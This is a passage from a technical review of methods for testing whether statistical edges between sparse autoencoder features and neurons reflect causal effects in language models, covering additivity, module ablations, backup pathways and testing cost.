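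Effects on the loss also fail to add up within single features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits each feature's contribution into a part along the direction in which activations vary most and a remainder. For the 50 most important features of Pythia-1.4B, removing the first part raised the loss by a total of 0.56, and removing the remainder raised it by 2.35. These effects sum to 2.91, but removing the whole contributions raised the loss by 2.68. In Llama-3.1-8B, the separate effects summed to less than the effect of removing the whole contributions. An interaction in the loss is therefore weak evidence that two features work together, and a difference between logits is usually a better score.

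A joint test also can't check negative edges between features that exclude each other. At a token where only Monday's feature fires, removing Tuesday's feature as well changes nothing, so the interaction is exactly zero. Conversely, two features can fire independently and still interact strongly if a later layer responds only when both fire. A joint test therefore shows whether a statistical edge also matters for the output, but it can't confirm or refute the edge itself.

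### How additive SAE features are

The largest test of joint effects so far is in Ma, Mei and Sala's *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026). For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one token, removed random subsets of them and measured the effect on a behaviour such as subject–verb agreement. They left the rest of the activation vector unchanged, including the SAE's error. They used 384 subsets per prompt, fitting a formula to 256 of them and testing it on the other 128.

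A formula with one term per feature ranked the unseen subsets in nearly the same order as their measured effects, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 over 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs raised this to 0.996 and helped more than adding the same number of randomly chosen three-feature terms. This suggests that pairs of features do interact, but that most of the effect is additive.

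Steering, which adds feature directions to the activations, was much less additive than removing existing contributions, as the main experiments did. With 16 steering features in Llama-3.1 8B, the rank correlation was 0.587 with single terms alone and 0.779 with pairs included. Even with pairs, the formula left 39% of the variance unexplained.

Adding up ordinary single ablations might not work as well as the figure of 0.978 suggests, because the fitted terms average each feature's effect over many random subsets. In the example where either feature is enough, ablating one feature from the intact model has no effect, but the best additive formula gives each feature an effect of 0.5 and explains two thirds of the variance.

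Additivity also depends on the dictionary. Ma and colleagues compared the SAE's features with randomly rotated directions that span the same space and have the same total. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, single terms typically left 2% of the variance unexplained with SAE features and 12% with rotated ones. Both results came from the same network, so a pair's interaction depends partly on how the SAE divides the activations.

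They didn't start from an estimated graph, so we don't know whether features joined by a statistical edge interact more than other features do. To find out, we could compare joined pairs with unjoined pairs that fire together equally often and whose features have similar effects when changed one at a time.

### A procedure for edges between layers

A feature in one layer can act on a feature in a later layer, so we can test the edge itself:

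1. In documents that weren't used to estimate the graph, find tokens where the source feature fires.
2. Subtract the source's contribution from the activation vector, leave everything else unchanged, and run the rest of the model.
3. Record how much the target feature changes.
4. Repeat this for matched non-edges, which are pairs without an edge from the same layers, with similar firing rates and a source contribution of similar size.
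5. Count a response if the change exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, such as 10% of the target's original activation.
6. Report the hit rate, which is the share of edges that respond, next to the share of matched non-edges that do.
7. Test a random sample of all the other pairs to estimate how many effects the graph misses.

For example, suppose a graph has 10,000 edges out of a million possible pairs, and 60% of its edges respond, compared with 10% of matched non-edges. The edges then contain information beyond firing rates. But even if only 0.5% of randomly chosen non-edges respond, that implies about 4,950 effects outside the graph and 6,000 inside it, so the graph misses about 45% of all effects.

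For a conditional graph, the most useful non-edges to test are pairs of features that correlate strongly but have no edge. If changing one feature affects the other as often in these pairs as in pairs with an edge, conditioning on the other features hasn't helped to find effects. It also makes sense to report copies of the same feature in different layers separately, because they can inflate the hit rate. For example, removing the panic feature in one layer of GPT-2 would almost certainly weaken its counterpart in the next.

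An ablation measures the total effect over all paths, while an edge is supposed to represent only a direct effect. If units 1, 2 and 3 of the chain are in successive layers, lowering unit 1 by 1 lowers unit 3 by 0.36, although they have no direct link. To isolate the direct effect, we have to hold unit 2 at its original value during the ablation.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graph with the effect of ablating the earlier feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Their edges come from weights and activations on a particular prompt, which should make them easier to confirm than edges estimated from co-activation. Balcells and colleagues found that correlation only weakly predicted the effect of switching features off.

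They also compared the full pattern of changes that a perturbation caused in their replacement network with the pattern it caused in the original model. One layer after the perturbation, the two patterns had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over later layers. They kept attention fixed in these experiments, so the results leave out any influence a feature has by changing which tokens the model attends to.

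### Removing and amplifying modules

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whole modules from a co-activation graph. They ran short prompts through Gemma 2 2B, such as one asking for the capital of China after three examples. In each layer, they kept the features that were among the five most active at any token, then joined features in adjacent layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. After dropping features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected group as a module.

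Ablating the China module changed the model's top answer from Beijing to Madrid. Ablating the module for capitals made the model more likely to answer with "the" or "China". To steer the model, Deng and colleagues ablated a module for something in the prompt and amplified another, so that a question about China's capital got the answer Abuja when they amplified Nigeria. A concept here is a country or word, and a relation is what the prompt asks about it:

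| Success rate when changing | Concept | Relation | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |
| Country facts, one feature instead of a module | 83% | 83% | 75% |

Most of the modules were fairly specific. Ablating modules for country facts left the model's accuracy on other country facts at 100% and lowered its accuracy on translation to 93%. Ablating the verb modules, which were less specific, lowered accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

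These results show that the chosen features influence the answers, but they don't test the edges. Like the hub ablations in graph probing, the experiments remove nodes, and the result would be the same if the features in a module had no edges between them. A module beat a single feature by 10 to 15 percentage points, but it also contains more features. A fairer comparison would pit the module against the same number of features, chosen by their individual effects without using the graph.

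The edges may reflect little more than two features firing on the same word. The prompt about capitals has about 30 words, and any two features that each fire only on the word "China" correlate at exactly 1 over that prompt, whatever they represent. Deng and colleagues also chose the modules by hand, partly by ablating them and looking at what changed. But they then tested the steering on differently worded prompts, so the success rates aren't just a result of that choice.

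The earlier version, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, covered only countries and reported that a relation's features tend to have stronger effects in later layers. The full study added tasks and found the same trend for past tense and first letters, but the opposite trend for translation languages and capitalization.

### Which inputs are enough for a neuron

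*Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) uses neurons instead of SAE features. A feed-forward neuron (one in the blocks between attention layers) adds up contributions from the token, earlier neurons and attention outputs before applying its activation function. Each contribution is the earlier component's activation times a fixed number from the weights. Knittel and Pfister scored each component by the variance of its contribution, kept the highest-scoring ones and replaced the rest with their averages. They did this for every feed-forward neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

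With 5% of the components, the reduced input still distinguished active from inactive neurons with an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers. In the middle layers, a random 25% of the components gave an AUROC of only about 0.7 to 0.86. But a neuron in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 has about 43,000 earlier components, so even 5% leaves more than 2,000 edges.

The main experiment changed only the direct input to one neuron at a time. Knittel and Pfister therefore also reduced the inputs of all neurons at once, so that errors could build up through the model. Perplexity changed little when they kept a moderate share of the components. For the two smaller GPT-2 models, the advantage over keeping the most variable components shrank noticeably as the share kept fell from 10% to 5%. For Qwen, it shrank between 25% and 15%.

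Knittel and Pfister acknowledge that this shows the selected inputs are sufficient, not that they are necessary. Suppose a neuron adds up two identical inputs. If we keep either one and replace the other with its average, the sum varies half as much, but its correlation with the original sum is still 1. Either input is therefore sufficient for that result and neither is necessary, even though both influence the neuron, so an edge missing from a sufficient set may still be real.

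### An early negative result

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to find directions in activation space that interact as little as possible. They estimated how strongly each direction affects each direction in the next layer, then ablated the edges. To remove the edge from a source direction to a target direction, they computed the next layer once with the source set to zero and once normally. They took the target's value from the first computation and all other values from the second, then ran the rest of the network. The source therefore kept its effect on everything except the target.

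Bushnaq and colleagues removed edges from weakest to strongest while the network still performed well. In small image classifiers, about 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy from falling by more than 0.1 percentage points. In GPT-2, they could remove 80% to 95% of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1, but ordinary principal components did almost as well. The new directions were also no easier to interpret, and the graph had no clear modules. They called this a negative result and suspected that language models have more features than dimensions, which their method doesn't allow.

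A loss increase of 0.1 is fairly large, since it raises perplexity by about 10%. Between two layers with 768 directions each, the remaining 5% to 20% of edges would number 29,000 to 118,000. Knittel and Pfister kept a similar share of connections and described the result as striking sparsity. The experiments measure different things, but their conclusions differ mainly because Bushnaq and colleagues wanted a graph that people could read. We learn little from the share of edges a network can do without unless we also know how many remain and how well a simple baseline does.

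### Backup pathways

A real link can look absent because something else takes over when we remove the source. This happens when GPT-2 does indirect object identification, the name-completion task in InterpBench. Three attention heads normally copy the right name to the output, and eight others act as backups. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three main heads, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, as in the example where either feature is enough.

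Gong and colleagues looked for backup heads by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed. They ranked the candidates by how much the effect of ablation grew. This placed the eight known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score based only on the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on the amount of damage.

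The AUROC makes the method look more reliable than it is. Only eight of the 141 candidates are known backups, and the average precision was 0.56. In tests on four kinds of mechanism, the ranking agreed with a separate measure of compensation in 11 of 12 cases, but the agreement was weak, averaging 0.12.

To test an edge between two features, we can ablate the source while holding the other units at their original values, which prevents them from compensating. We can also ablate near-duplicate features as a group, since one left in place may be enough to keep the target active. Ameisen and colleagues argue that necessity is too strict a requirement, because language models often use several mechanisms in parallel. An edge that fails a single ablation test may therefore still be real.

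### Unusual activations

An ablation can also produce an effect when there is no specific link between two features. For example, removing the feature for dogs but leaving those for leashes and barking gives the later layers a combination that may never have occurred in training. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their edge ablations.

Normalization causes a more predictable error. Before each block, the model divides the activation vector by a measure of its size. If one feature accounts for half the vector's squared length and is at right angles to the rest, removing it makes everything else 41% larger after normalization. Nearly every later feature may then respond, even those with no link to the source, so the matched non-edges need sources with contributions of similar size. Another control is to subtract a random vector of the same length.

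We can also keep the normalization at its original value. When Gong and colleagues did this, the AUROC for finding backups rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so rescaling had made the backups harder to find rather than creating a false signal.

Smaller changes keep the model closer to its usual activations. Ma and colleagues found that removing only half of each contribution made the effects more additive in eight of nine settings. Some of the interaction in a full ablation may therefore come from the size of the change. But smaller changes also have smaller effects, which are harder to distinguish from noise.

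Replacing an activation with its average instead of zero helps with neurons that are rarely near zero. It makes little difference for an SAE feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens, because the feature's average is close to zero. The feature's value at a similar token in another document may be a better replacement.

### The cost of testing

One run with a source feature removed shows the response of every later feature, so edges between layers don't have to be tested one at a time. With 32,768 features per layer and 100 prompts per source, testing all the sources in a layer takes 3.3 million runs, while testing each of the billion pairs with the next layer separately would take 107 billion. We lose this advantage if we ablate single edges, as Bushnaq and colleagues did, because each target then needs its own computation of the next layer.

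Joint tests within a layer have no such shortcut. Testing the 57,047 edges in the preliminary Gemma graph, again on 100 prompts each, would take 5.7 million runs with both features removed, plus the single ablations. Both features also have to fire at the same token, and 100 such prompts may be hard to find for rare features. A random sample of a few hundred edges is enough to estimate the hit rate, but it doesn't show which of the untested edges are false.

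Gradients can narrow down the candidate edges, because a single backward pass through the model estimates how a small change in each source would affect one target. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that gradients correctly predict the sign of a real ablation's effect far more often than probes do.

But gradients in the intact model miss backups for the same reason that single ablations do. If either of two features is enough, a small change in one has no effect, so its gradient is zero. Gong and colleagues instead computed gradients both before and after removing the main heads. This found the backups with an AUROC of 0.94, about as well as their full ablations did. The same approach could work for features. We would remove a feature or a group of near-duplicates, then run full ablations only on the features whose gradients grow.
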